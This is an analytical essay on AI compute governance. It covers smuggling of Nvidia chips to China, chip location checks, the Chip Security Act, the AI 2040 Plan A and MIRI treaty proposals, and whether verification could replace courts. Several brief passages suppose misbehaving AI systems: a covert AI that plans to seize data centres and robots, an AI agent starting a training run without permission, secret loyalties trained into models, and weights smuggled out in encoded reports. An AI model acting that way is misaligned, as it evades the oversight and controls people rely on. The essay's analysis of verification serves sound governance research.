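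The United States has since sanctioned Megaspeed over the risk that its chips could go to China illegally. *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters account in The Straits Times, describes internal records of $13.3 billion in contracts, deposits, loans and other transactions, some of which overlap. They include an $804 million order for 249 modules of Blackwell chips. The price of about $3.2 million per module suggests that each was a full rack of 72 chips, which would make that order alone almost 18,000 chips. Reuters could not establish which orders went through, who used all the equipment, or whether the parties had the licences they needed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026), and the Justice and Commerce departments are investigating.

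More direct evidence came from loan documents. A Shanghai company offered a rack of Blackwell chips as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and the filings included a serial number. Bloomberg's investigation, published in The Business Times as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), places the rack in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed and to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that the borrower calls its relationship with Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once said that such racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle. The filings are good evidence that a controlled rack reached China, but they do not show who sent it.

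Public records show much smaller quantities. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, read government procurement contracts and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found trade records of 50 shipments, together worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 per chip, that would buy about 450 chips.

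A contract shows that someone agreed to buy a chip, but not when the chip entered China. For example, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists a state-owned institute's purchase of four A100s that could have been in China since before October 2022. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, which is reasonable because it counted only chips named in the documents. Even so, hundreds of chips in open records are weak support for an estimate of hundreds of thousands. That estimate depends mainly on the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations and on Epoch AI's assumptions about undetected cases.

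There are also ways around the controls besides smuggling finished chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes allegations that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. A register that began with Nvidia's sales would not have included any of those chips.

### Checking where a chip is

As far as the public record shows, no technical check on the chips themselves exposed any of these cases. CNAS recommended such a check in 2025. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometres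 from Singapore, so a server in Singapore would receive a reply from a chip in Shanghai after at least 38 milliseconds.

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, provided nobody has extracted the key, but a slow reply proves little because a busy network can make a nearby chip seem distant. The method therefore lets an honest owner prove that a chip is not in China. It cannot locate a chip that has stopped answering, though investigators would know which serial number to ask about and which exporter had sold the chip.

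Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that engineers have demonstrated location checks based on signal delays on H100s. Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool combines signal delays with operating data from the servers. On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang was due to face questions from Congress, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that its records are used in Commerce Department audits. Those chips probably provide no more than one or two per cent of the world's AI compute.

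A compulsory check on every exported chip would have helped with some of the known cases and not with others:

| Case | What a location check would have done |
|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | Probably flagged them, if the allegations are true, when the chips failed to answer from the approved site |
| Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips | Shown how many were running at approved sites, but a chip in a box is as silent as one that has left the country |
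| A100s at Chinese institutes | Probably nothing, since many are older than any such check |
| Chips that TSMC allegedly made for Huawei | Nothing, since they were not American exports |
| Chinese companies renting chips in Malaysia | Nothing, since the chips were where they were supposed to be |

The last row may involve a lot of compute. The Megaspeed records repeatedly list a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba as a customer for computing services, with refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion in March 2025 alone. The rules at the time generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and Epoch AI leaves such use out of its estimate. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues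 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the same rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. To enforce the rental rule, officials need to know who a data centre's real customers are, and they cannot learn this from signal delays.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. In November, negotiators were still deciding whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, with a final text expected in December.

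The requirement is looser than the name suggests, since a mechanism could be either a signal-delay check or a periodic audit. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have accepted American companies' certification that they still controlled their chips. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, makes a good objection to the audits in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*: the bill requires them to be "periodic" but not random or at short notice, so a cheat could prepare for them. Commerce would choose among the options, and if it chose the weakest, it would learn little more than it does now from companies' paperwork.

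The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision two weeks later to impose location checks on its own customers makes Foster's account easier to believe.

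The industry also objects on security grounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location features would create new weaknesses for hackers to exploit, and Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The bill's supporters respond, in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill does not require anything that would hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. This addresses the fear that Washington could turn off a customer's chips, but not the concern that any added software can have bugs. However, a program that only answers a timed message gives attackers less to exploit than most software already running on a server.

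China objects to tracking for different reasons. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. A Chinese company that buys chips legally has good reason not to want a component under a foreign government's control, and tracking could push such buyers towards Huawei. Beijing would also have no reason to trust any future treaty check that depends on an American company's keys and servers.

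Congress is also considering paying informants, as CNAS recommended. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. Informants could expose a false customer or a diverted shipment even when the paperwork seemed to be in order.

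### How a covert project would differ

The smugglers in these cases were running businesses and had to find customers, so they posted listings and talked to strangers, some of whom were reporters. Their buyers signed contracts and took out loans. A government assembling chips for a secret project would do much less of this, so journalists would have fewer ways to discover the project. If the detection rate for commercial smuggling is about 25%, the rate for a disciplined state project could well be lower.

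However, to build a training cluster from 660,000 smuggled H100e scattered among many companies and universities, someone would have to bring thousands of them together. This would leave physical evidence that a small reseller never does.

The controls have also had very little enforcement. CNAS estimates that smugglers made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, more than double the $55 million a year that the Commerce Department's export bureau had for enforcement. The United States cannot send inspectors into Chinese data centres, and China has not agreed to help. Under a treaty, both states would register their chips, admit inspectors and promise to explain any missing chip, which would count as a breach. The smuggling figures are therefore good evidence of what happens when one country polices a valuable product alone on a small budget, but much weaker evidence of how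 a system that both sides had accepted and paid for would perform.

Even perfect tracking would not expose the kind of secret project that worries Kokotajlo. An American company could train AGI on chips it had bought or rented legally, and those chips would pass every location check.

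## AI 2040 and the MIRI treaty draft: two plans for catching covert projects

Export controls have never given American and Chinese inspectors access to each other's chips, but a treaty could. Two groups have detailed what such a treaty might require. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, would stop large-scale AI development altogether. Both groups assume that a government may cheat, but a hidden project of a given size would matter much more under MIRI's treaty than under Plan A.

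### The deal in AI 2040

Plan A assumes that someone will eventually build superintelligence and, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), aims to slow its development until the world is ready. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. Its scenario stipulates that the American government makes good decisions, while the Chinese government behaves as Kokotajlo's team thinks it really would, which includes cheating when that is to its advantage.

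Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move all of them into data centres that the other side can audit. Controlling new chips is easier because so few companies design or make them. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres, and investigators should be able to find most of the others through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander reports an estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo estimated that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

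Alexander says the monitoring equipment, which includes network taps, would take a year or two to prepare. Kokotajlo estimates an initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, after which monitoring might add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) supports the general timetable. It finds that governments could check compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that some other AI activities would probably be harder to verify.

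Companies would keep training better models under a ceiling that both governments raised together. Most of the improvement would come from more compute, because the governments would hold back new algorithms. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at about the level of the best human experts, and AI systems at that level would work on alignment. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

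### What becomes public and what stays sealed

Plan A would have two kinds of data centre. Inference centres would run only approved models, for chatbots, business software and robots. Anyone could send requests in, but only verified outputs of those models could come out. Research centres would handle training and experiments, the work that could set off an intelligence explosion. Each research centre would be a campus shared by several companies, and American and Chinese monitors would make sure that every company logged what it did.

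The logs would go into three databases. The first would hold model weights, the intermediate numbers a model produces as it runs, and some training data and settings, and no human could read it. The second would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning, and only people on the campus could read it directly. The third would be public and record everything that entered or left. An outsider could request almost anything from the second database, or ask an AI to search it and write a report, and the answer would then be public. Members of the public could also rent compute on the campus and run experiments with the same access as the companies' researchers.

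To keep the weights from leaking, the campus would send out no more than about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a model with a trillion one-byte weights could still leave in 12 days. Alexander writes that stealing the weights would take decades, but that would require a model hundreds of times larger or a much tighter limit. The auction for outgoing bandwidth probably offers better protection, because a thief would have to outbid everyone else in public for days, and the stolen data would end up in a database that anyone could examine.

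Customers' conversations would fall under separate rules that depend on the use. AI systems that do AI research would have to run on the research campuses. Those that design robots or chip factories, or work on dangerous biology, could run in inference centres but would leave a permanent record. Most other uses could go unrecorded, but only on models some way behind the best.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that very little AI use would be guaranteed to be private. Under the plan's limits, 100,000 H100e worldwide could run with no records, 100 million could keep records of only some conversations, and 100 billion could run with full records. Guaranteed privacy would cover about a millionth of the compute the plan eventually allows. If people come to use AI for nearly everything, a government that tapped all of it could watch nearly everything they do. One of the plan's creators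 replied that the plan would still work with far more private use, and that most alternatives would lead to worse surveillance. He accepted that the two governments could adopt the plan and later drop its privacy rules.

### Four levels of openness

Kokotajlo's team compares four ways to treat AI research. The last column of the table gives the team's estimates of how much algorithmic progress would reach covert projects.

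| Level | Where the research happens | What outsiders see | Share of progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | On the campuses, with remote access for anyone | Nearly all code, experiments and results, but not weights | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Inside a guarded boundary that researchers can leave | Reports approved by both governments, perhaps with redactions | About 47% |
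| Algorithmic security | Inside a boundary that researchers and auditors cannot leave | The finished models, but almost nothing about how they work | About 14% |
| Halt to compute-intensive research | Nowhere | Evidence that the chips are not doing research | No new methods to leak |

With filtered transparency, the methods would leak mainly through people who remembered them after going home. Algorithmic security would prevent this by keeping everyone on site and forbidding them to send messages. Even the auditors' reports would be risky, because someone could hide encoded weights in them. Governments would then learn too little to check the judgement of the auditors inside, and would have to trust them.

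AI 2040 recommends total transparency. A halt belongs to a separate plan, Plan S, although the AI 2040 scenario includes a halt of about six months in 2029. Even under total transparency, only about two-thirds of progress would leak, because some of it is hard to copy. A new model design fits in a short document, but a huge training dataset or software tailored to one kind of chip does not. The leak percentages are very rough, and the AI 2040 team says its members are not security experts.

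### How large a hidden project could be

The main risk to the deal is that China or the United States keeps some chips back. Kokotajlo's team imagines that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both the Chinese effort and US enforcement are competent. The team estimates with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

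In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. In one branch, the covert project has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total. This is lower than the team's own median, which readers of its detailed analysis put at 1.5 million in July. The median does not account for the chance that someone later finds the project.

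| Share of world compute | H100e | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 14 days |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 6 days |
| 0.75% | 1.5 million | 2 days |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 1 day |

Even the smallest of these projects could pass California's threshold in two weeks. It would be slow only compared with lawful AI research, which would get about half of the 200 million H100e, or about 200 times as much compute as a covert project with 500,000. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), the team replied that a hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. For a project of 500,000 H100e, that implies a leading laboratory with about 15 million.

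In its reply, the team estimates a 10% chance that such a project would secretly reach AI better than top human experts before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal collapses or seriously weakens by then. The team is therefore much more worried that the two governments will fall out than that one of them will win by stealth. Alexander similarly expects that a hidden 1.5% of compute would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion that gave its owner a decisive advantage.

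The smuggling record makes the size estimate look plausible. Epoch AI's central figure of 660,000 H100e smuggled to China by the end of 2025 would be 0.33% of the scenario's total, and its whole interval falls within the team's range. But the two estimates measure different things. Smugglers supplied many separate buyers, and their chips would be several years old by 2029. A state planning to break a treaty could also hold back chips it had bought legally or made itself.

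The forecast that a covert project would stay behind depends on the project's methods as well as its chips. One reader worried that a hidden project might discover a design closer to the human brain, which learns from far less data than current models do. The team replied that people have long searched for such designs without success, and that sudden improvements that work with little compute have been rare. That is reasonable evidence about the past, but a state might assign many AI researchers to the problem.

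### The price of publishing methods

Openness would make it harder to cheat at declared sites, but easier elsewhere, because covert projects could use the research that leaks. Suppose lawful research makes training ten times as efficient over several years, and the leak percentages apply on a logarithmic scale, so that a project that gets half of a hundredfold gain becomes ten times as efficient. Total transparency would then make the covert project 10^0.67, or 4.7, times as efficient. The table shows the effective compute of 500,000 hidden H100e, relative to the training methods in use when the deal began.

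| Level | If lawful methods improve tenfold | If they improve twofold |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 2.3 million H100e | 800,000 |
| Filtered transparency | 1.5 million | 690,000 |
| Algorithmic security | 690,000 | 550,000 |

A covert project would benefit only slightly more if everything were published after a twofold gain than if the strictest secrecy were kept after a tenfold gain. This supports the team's main answer to the leaks, which is to prevent the discovery of dangerous new methods. Plan A relies on more chips because a covert project cannot copy them as it could a leaked method. The governments would also steer companies towards methods that work only at very large scale.

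AI 2040 recommends openness because it considers bad regulation a greater risk than covert projects. Officials would have to decide which capabilities were too dangerous and which algorithms to ban. If the research were secret, their best-informed advisers would work for the companies being regulated. Publishing it would let outsiders check that advice, and judges and legislators could see whether a regulator was treating companies fairly.

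A company would also find it harder to cheat at a declared site. It could guess what tests a few overworked auditors would run, but not what thousands of outsiders might look for in the logs, especially if some of them worked for its competitors. Competitors would also copy any useful method at once, removing much of the reason to develop it. The team gives the example of models that reason in a form people cannot read. Each company now has an incentive to research such models in case a rival does, but under total transparency it would know if a rival had started.

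This part of the plan also most directly addresses Kokotajlo's original fear that a company and the White House would hide a project together. If American officials let a company train a secret loyalty into its models, the Chinese monitors would have the records and the public could search them, so the two governments would have to collude to hide it. This protection would not cover an American project on undeclared chips. The Chinese would have to find such a project the same way the Americans would have to find a Chinese one.

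The team admits that leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably dislike the proposal. Companies would lose their advantage over competitors, and the government would give information to a geopolitical rival. Openness might also discourage some safety research, because a company that tested its models for bad behaviour could not hide embarrassing results.

One critic commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement would do nearly the opposite. He would restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, punish them for spreading it, and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and vice versa. He points out that the United States has restricted what experts may publish about military radar since the Second World War. He wants to slow research everywhere, and stopping researchers from sharing ideas would probably do that. But another participant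 asked what would happen if someone then discovered how to build superintelligence on very little hardware. Both governments would know the method, and each could use it without the other finding out. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad, and valued the restrictions mainly for the delay.

### Davidson's objection to stockpiling compute

Plan A would hold back algorithms while the number of chips kept growing. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that this would make any breakdown of the deal much more dangerous. The chips would be serving customers, but a government that broke the deal could quickly switch them to AI research.

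By Davidson's reading of the plan, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Kokotajlo's team estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (5^2, or 25, times as fast) and about 14 hours in 2040 (5^4, or 625, times as fast). The published research would make things worse, because a cheat could immediately use every algorithm that the two governments had banned.

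Kokotajlo accepts that this is a problem, and one of the plan's four principles is that its effects should be reversible. If the deal broke down, the two sides would destroy the data centres built since the deal began. Each country would put its centres where the other could reach them, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the other side.

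Davidson doubts that this would work. Inspectors who needed several days to confirm a violation might be too late, and the cheating country could copy its weights and methods elsewhere before it was bombed. He is most concerned that leaders would not go through with the attack. Suppose the United States cheated in 2040, when China would have a little over half as much compute as the United States. If each side destroyed the other's data centres, both would be left with chips they had kept in storage since before the deal, and China would have only a tenth as much compute as the United States. China would have wrecked its own economy and ended up in a weaker position. The two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheating country could soon rebuild.

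How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. For someone almost certain that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill everyone, a faster one is not much worse. But Davidson also considers a world in which a compute shortage would have prevented the explosion and the risk of extinction was about 10%, so Plan A could create the danger it was supposed to prevent.

Davidson would instead start by stopping the growth in chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could add chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to give up chips they already had. But better algorithms would leak to covert projects. Davidson suggests reducing the leaks through better security and software that runs well only on the lawful projects' hardware. He is not sure which approach is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A.

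### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI would stop the growth of both chips and algorithms. Its draft envisages a coalition led by the United States and China and has three main rules:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are allowed under monitoring.
- Any group of chips with more than 16 H100e of capacity must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.
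- Nobody may do research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the European Union's notification threshold and a hundredth of California's. Sixteen H100s cost about $480,000 at $30,000 each. At 40% utilisation, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. A university department could therefore keep a small cluster without inspectors, but could not train a forbidden model on it in any reasonable time.

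MIRI argues for a ban because it believes nobody knows how to control a superintelligence or how much more training would produce one. A small mistake could be fatal if the limit on training were close to the dangerous level, so MIRI sets it far below what companies already do. People could keep using current models that are safe. The draft comes with a commentary, comparisons with existing agreements and a plan for introducing the rules in stages.

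MIRI thinks these rules would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, but concedes that the political will does not exist. It also accepts that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. While the ban lasted, the world would go without better models and any medicines or other discoveries they might have produced.

AI Futures Project calls a shutdown a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. It prefers Plan A mainly because it expects any agreement to weaken over time. Under a shutdown, governments would have to keep giving up the benefits of AI while seeing little in return, and if the agreement collapsed after 15 years, the world might be no better prepared. By then, Plan A would have produced expert-level AI to work on alignment. MIRI's supporters can reply that building millions of such systems is the risk they want to avoid.

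A limit on training would not stay effective for long without a limit on research. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, in about 27 months a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP would match what now takes 10^25, and in four and a half years it would match what now takes 10^26. The treaty could lower its ceiling to compensate, but inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller groups of chips.

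### Checking limits on research

Inspectors cannot enforce the research rule by counting chips, because developing a new algorithm may take only a whiteboard and a small cluster that the treaty does not restrict. They have to rely mostly on what researchers say in interviews, where they work, what they publish, and whether any of them reports a violation.

Inspectors could also look for gaps in publishing, such as a group of well-known AI researchers who all leave their universities and publish nothing further. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A gap would be a reason to ask questions but would not prove a violation, since the researchers might have founded an ordinary company or obeyed the treaty and changed fields.

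The rule's scope would also be hard to define. A mathematician who finds a faster way to solve a common optimisation problem may have no interest in AI and still make training cheaper. Banning such work would restrict a large part of computer science, but if the treaty allowed it, people doing forbidden research could describe their work in the same terms. Inspectors would often have to judge what someone intended, which is much less certain than counting chips and more open to abuse by a government that wanted to silence a scientist.

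Plan A avoids part of this difficulty because it tries to control research where the large computers are. Researchers could still think and publish freely elsewhere. Whether that is enough depends on what share of progress requires large experiments. One participant in the discussion of the announcement estimated about 90%, in which case controlling the research campuses would cover most progress. The critic who wants to restrict publication expects someone to find a method that works on modest hardware, in which case neither the campuses nor MIRI's 16-chip limit would protect much.

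### Finding undeclared data centres

Both plans depend on finding chips that a government has not declared, but in very different quantities. In AI 2040, Kokotajlo's team worries about hundreds of thousands of H100 equivalents. Under MIRI's draft treaty, 1,000 H100s could exceed the training limit in a month.

| Source of evidence | A project of 500,000 H100e, the concern in AI 2040 | A project of 1,000 H100s, enough to break MIRI's limit |
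|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | The missing chips are 0.25% of the scenario's world total | The missing chips are 0.0005% of the same total |
| Power use | About 650 megawatts with H100s, or 160 with chips three years newer | A little over one megawatt |
| Satellite images | Likely to show a large new site, but not what its chips do | Unlikely to distinguish the building from many others |
| Intelligence and informants | Many suppliers, builders and engineers who might talk | Perhaps a few dozen people |

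Inspectors under the MIRI treaty draft would not need to catch every smaller project, because a training run slightly above the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would still produce a model much weaker than those in use today. The low limit gives inspectors a margin of safety. A state that wanted superintelligence would have to go far beyond it, which would require more chips, electricity and people.

MIRI's researchers prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Inspectors can start from the few factories that make the chips, whereas a data centre can be almost anywhere and gets harder to spot every year. A search of public sources between 2019 and 2025 found more than 500 large AI computing clusters, but these held only an estimated 10 to 20% of total capacity. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and secret sources, but they would still have to work out what was inside each building.

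Tracking works only if the records are very accurate. If the two governments could not account for 0.5% of 200 million H100e, the gap would be 1 million H100e, twice the size of the covert project in the scenario. Some of the missing chips would have broken, and others would be recording errors, so inspectors would have to watch old chips being destroyed and reconcile sales records from many companies. Those records may be incomplete for chips sold before the treaty, so MIRI's draft has an appendix on ways to locate existing chips and bring them under monitoring.

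Power data and satellite images are more useful for checking a particular suspicion than for proving that no hidden site exists. If investigators learned from records that 100,000 chips had disappeared in one region, they could look there for new substations and cooling equipment. They would then need to inspect any suspicious building to find out what it contained, and they would need a way to settle the dispute if the host government refused the inspection or offered an innocent explanation.

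Spies and informants are the main protection against a project that is missing from the records. One critic of Plan A, who would rather dismantle the industry that makes AI chips, puts the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, but gives no calculation. He also thinks that governments frightened enough to sign such a treaty would not want to cheat. Another participant answered that, however dangerous both governments thought AI was, each would still gain an advantage over its rival by having slightly more capable AI than the treaty allowed. Kokotajlo's team hopes that reliable lie detectors and AI auditors will make both sides confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, but neither technology is ready yet.

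The two plans also differ in what an undetected project could do. A project with 100,000 H100e would be far behind the lawful projects in AI 2040, but under a halt it could soon have the most advanced AI in the world. On this view, MIRI's treaty has to be much better at detecting hidden projects. The critic who favours dismantling the chip industry disagrees, because under Plan A a hidden AI could plan to seize huge data centres and a robot army that already existed. After a halt, it would first have to get someone to build them, and other governments would probably notice the factories.

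## Could compute verification make courts unnecessary?

Both AI 2040 and MIRI's treaty draft would work only if someone decided whether a suspicious reading was a breach. Within a country, a court usually makes the final decision. None of the verification designs described so far includes a proposal to eliminate courts, so the idea that technical checks could replace them is a hypothesis, though there is a good argument for it.

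A court acts only after someone complains, and the complainant usually needs a subpoena or a whistleblower to get evidence. A network tap works every day and doesn't depend on a whistleblower. A verifier that made 300 checks a day would probably catch a company falsifying 0.1% of its records within ten days. In the leading American case on safety inspections, the Supreme Court ruled 985 days after a business owner turned the inspector away. In that time, 100,000 H100s could finish about 34 training runs at California's compute threshold. That was a test case, and most owners let the inspector in, but even an ordinary lawsuit can last longer than the training run it concerns.

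The argument that compute verification could make courts unnecessary is about detecting violations, which courts were never very good at. Most of a court's work comes after a violation is detected, and verification affects each part of that work differently.

| What courts do | Effect of verification | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Compel documents and testimony | Reduces the need | Audits produce computing records automatically, but not plans, test results or conversations |
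| Authorise entry | Creates more need at first | Somebody has to authorise the monitoring device |
| Settle disputed facts | Replaces part of the work and adds some | Devices can measure computing, but people will dispute the readings |
| Establish intent | Replaces very little | Fraud and a software fault can leave the same log |
| Protect trade secrets | Reduces the need | An auditing room releases only a verdict |
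| Correct a biased regulator | Creates more need | Officials gain a powerful new tool |
| Impose penalties | Could replace it technically, but would create more disputes | Chips can shut down automatically, and their owner will want a hearing |

### Where technical evidence runs out

Under Cankaya's design, a company must produce the traffic behind any hash the verifier picks, or fail the audit. Once the rules are in force, this works like a permanent subpoena that no judge has to enforce. California's attorney general had no comparable tool when, he alleges, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

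A compute audit would not show an investigator what engineers said to each other or which tests they chose not to run. This gap matters most for algorithmic progress, which compute checks can miss. METR could study that progress at Anthropic only with the company's permission. Without permission, an investigator would have to question researchers under oath, and only a court can punish a witness who refuses to answer. Compute verification is therefore weakest at detecting the kind of hidden progress that testimony is best at exposing, although the investigator still needs some reason to start asking questions.

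Technical checks also create new disputes. Suppose a regulator audits 100 companies, one of which falsifies 1% of its records, and technical faults make one honest record in 1,000 fail. If the regulator checks 300 records at each company, the cheat has a 96% chance of failing at least one check, but about 26 of the 99 honest companies will fail one too. If the regulator accuses only companies with two or more failures, it will wrongly accuse about four and have a one-in-six chance of missing the cheat. More checks would separate the two groups better, but any company facing a large fine would still want someone independent to examine the device and hear the company's explanation. Similarly, speed cameras issue fines automatically and most drivers pay, but a court hears the remaining cases.

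Intent is even harder to establish. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and many criminal laws punish only wilful breaches. A log can show that a cluster trained an undeclared model in March, but not whether the chief executive ordered it, an engineer mislabelled a job or an AI agent started it without permission. Hashes can help a little by showing whether anyone altered the records afterwards, since a cover-up is often good evidence of intent.

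With the encrypted permissions in AI 2040, a verifier could automatically penalize a failed audit by disabling the cluster within minutes. At the false-alarm rate above, this would shut down many honest businesses, and their owners would sue. Anthropic, which would be subject to such rules, thinks California should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*.

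Verification would do least to correct a biased regulator. An official could pursue every odd reading at a company that had criticised the president and ignore the same readings at a friendly one. If the White House were helping to hide a project and a tap's readings went only to the executive branch, nobody who could object would see them. A court can order officials to produce the readings and explain why they treated two companies differently. Kokotajlo's team calls the judicial system a core lever for enforcing reasonable safeguards, and thinks transparency makes effective judicial oversight much more likely rather than replacing it. A judge could consult public logs and ask independent experts to explain them, instead of relying on the company or the regulator.

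### An inspector at the data centre door

None of this evidence exists until someone enters the building. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable government searches of businesses as well as homes.

The 985-day case began on 11 September 1975, when a federal workplace-safety inspector visited an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, not through a complaint. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked to see a warrant. The inspector had none, so Barlow refused to let him into the staff area. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three for Barlow, holding that the agency needed a warrant or its equivalent.

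But the justices made the warrant easy to get. The agency could show that it had chosen Barlow's firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in an industry and how often each area needed inspecting, without having to show that he was probably breaking the law. It could also apply *ex parte* (without telling the owner), so a later visit could still be a surprise.

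These rules suit compute verification fairly well. Shavit's scheme already selects chips at random for statistical reasons, and a lottery among all registered clusters is about as neutral as a plan can be. If a court applied *Barlow's* to data centres, an inspector could enter without evidence of cheating. The lottery would miss an undeclared warehouse, but a plan could also cover every building that draws more than, say, 20 megawatts. That would include aluminium smelters, and a judge might reasonably ask why they should be inspected.

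A government that wanted to avoid warrants altogether would have to show that AI data centres belong to a "closely regulated" industry. The exception covers trades with so much government oversight that anyone who enters them should expect inspections. In November 1982, police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn under a New York law that allowed inspections without a warrant, and found stolen vehicles and parts. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld the search by six votes to three. It set three conditions for such inspections:

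- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the scheme.
- The law must limit inspections in a certain and regular way, so that it gives owners the protection a warrant would.

New York's rules for car dismantlers were fairly new, but the majority in *Burger* reasoned that car junkyards were a new branch of an old trade, junkyards and secondhand shops, that the state had regulated for many years. Data centres did not develop from a long-regulated trade, so a government that had just begun to regulate AI could not make the same argument.

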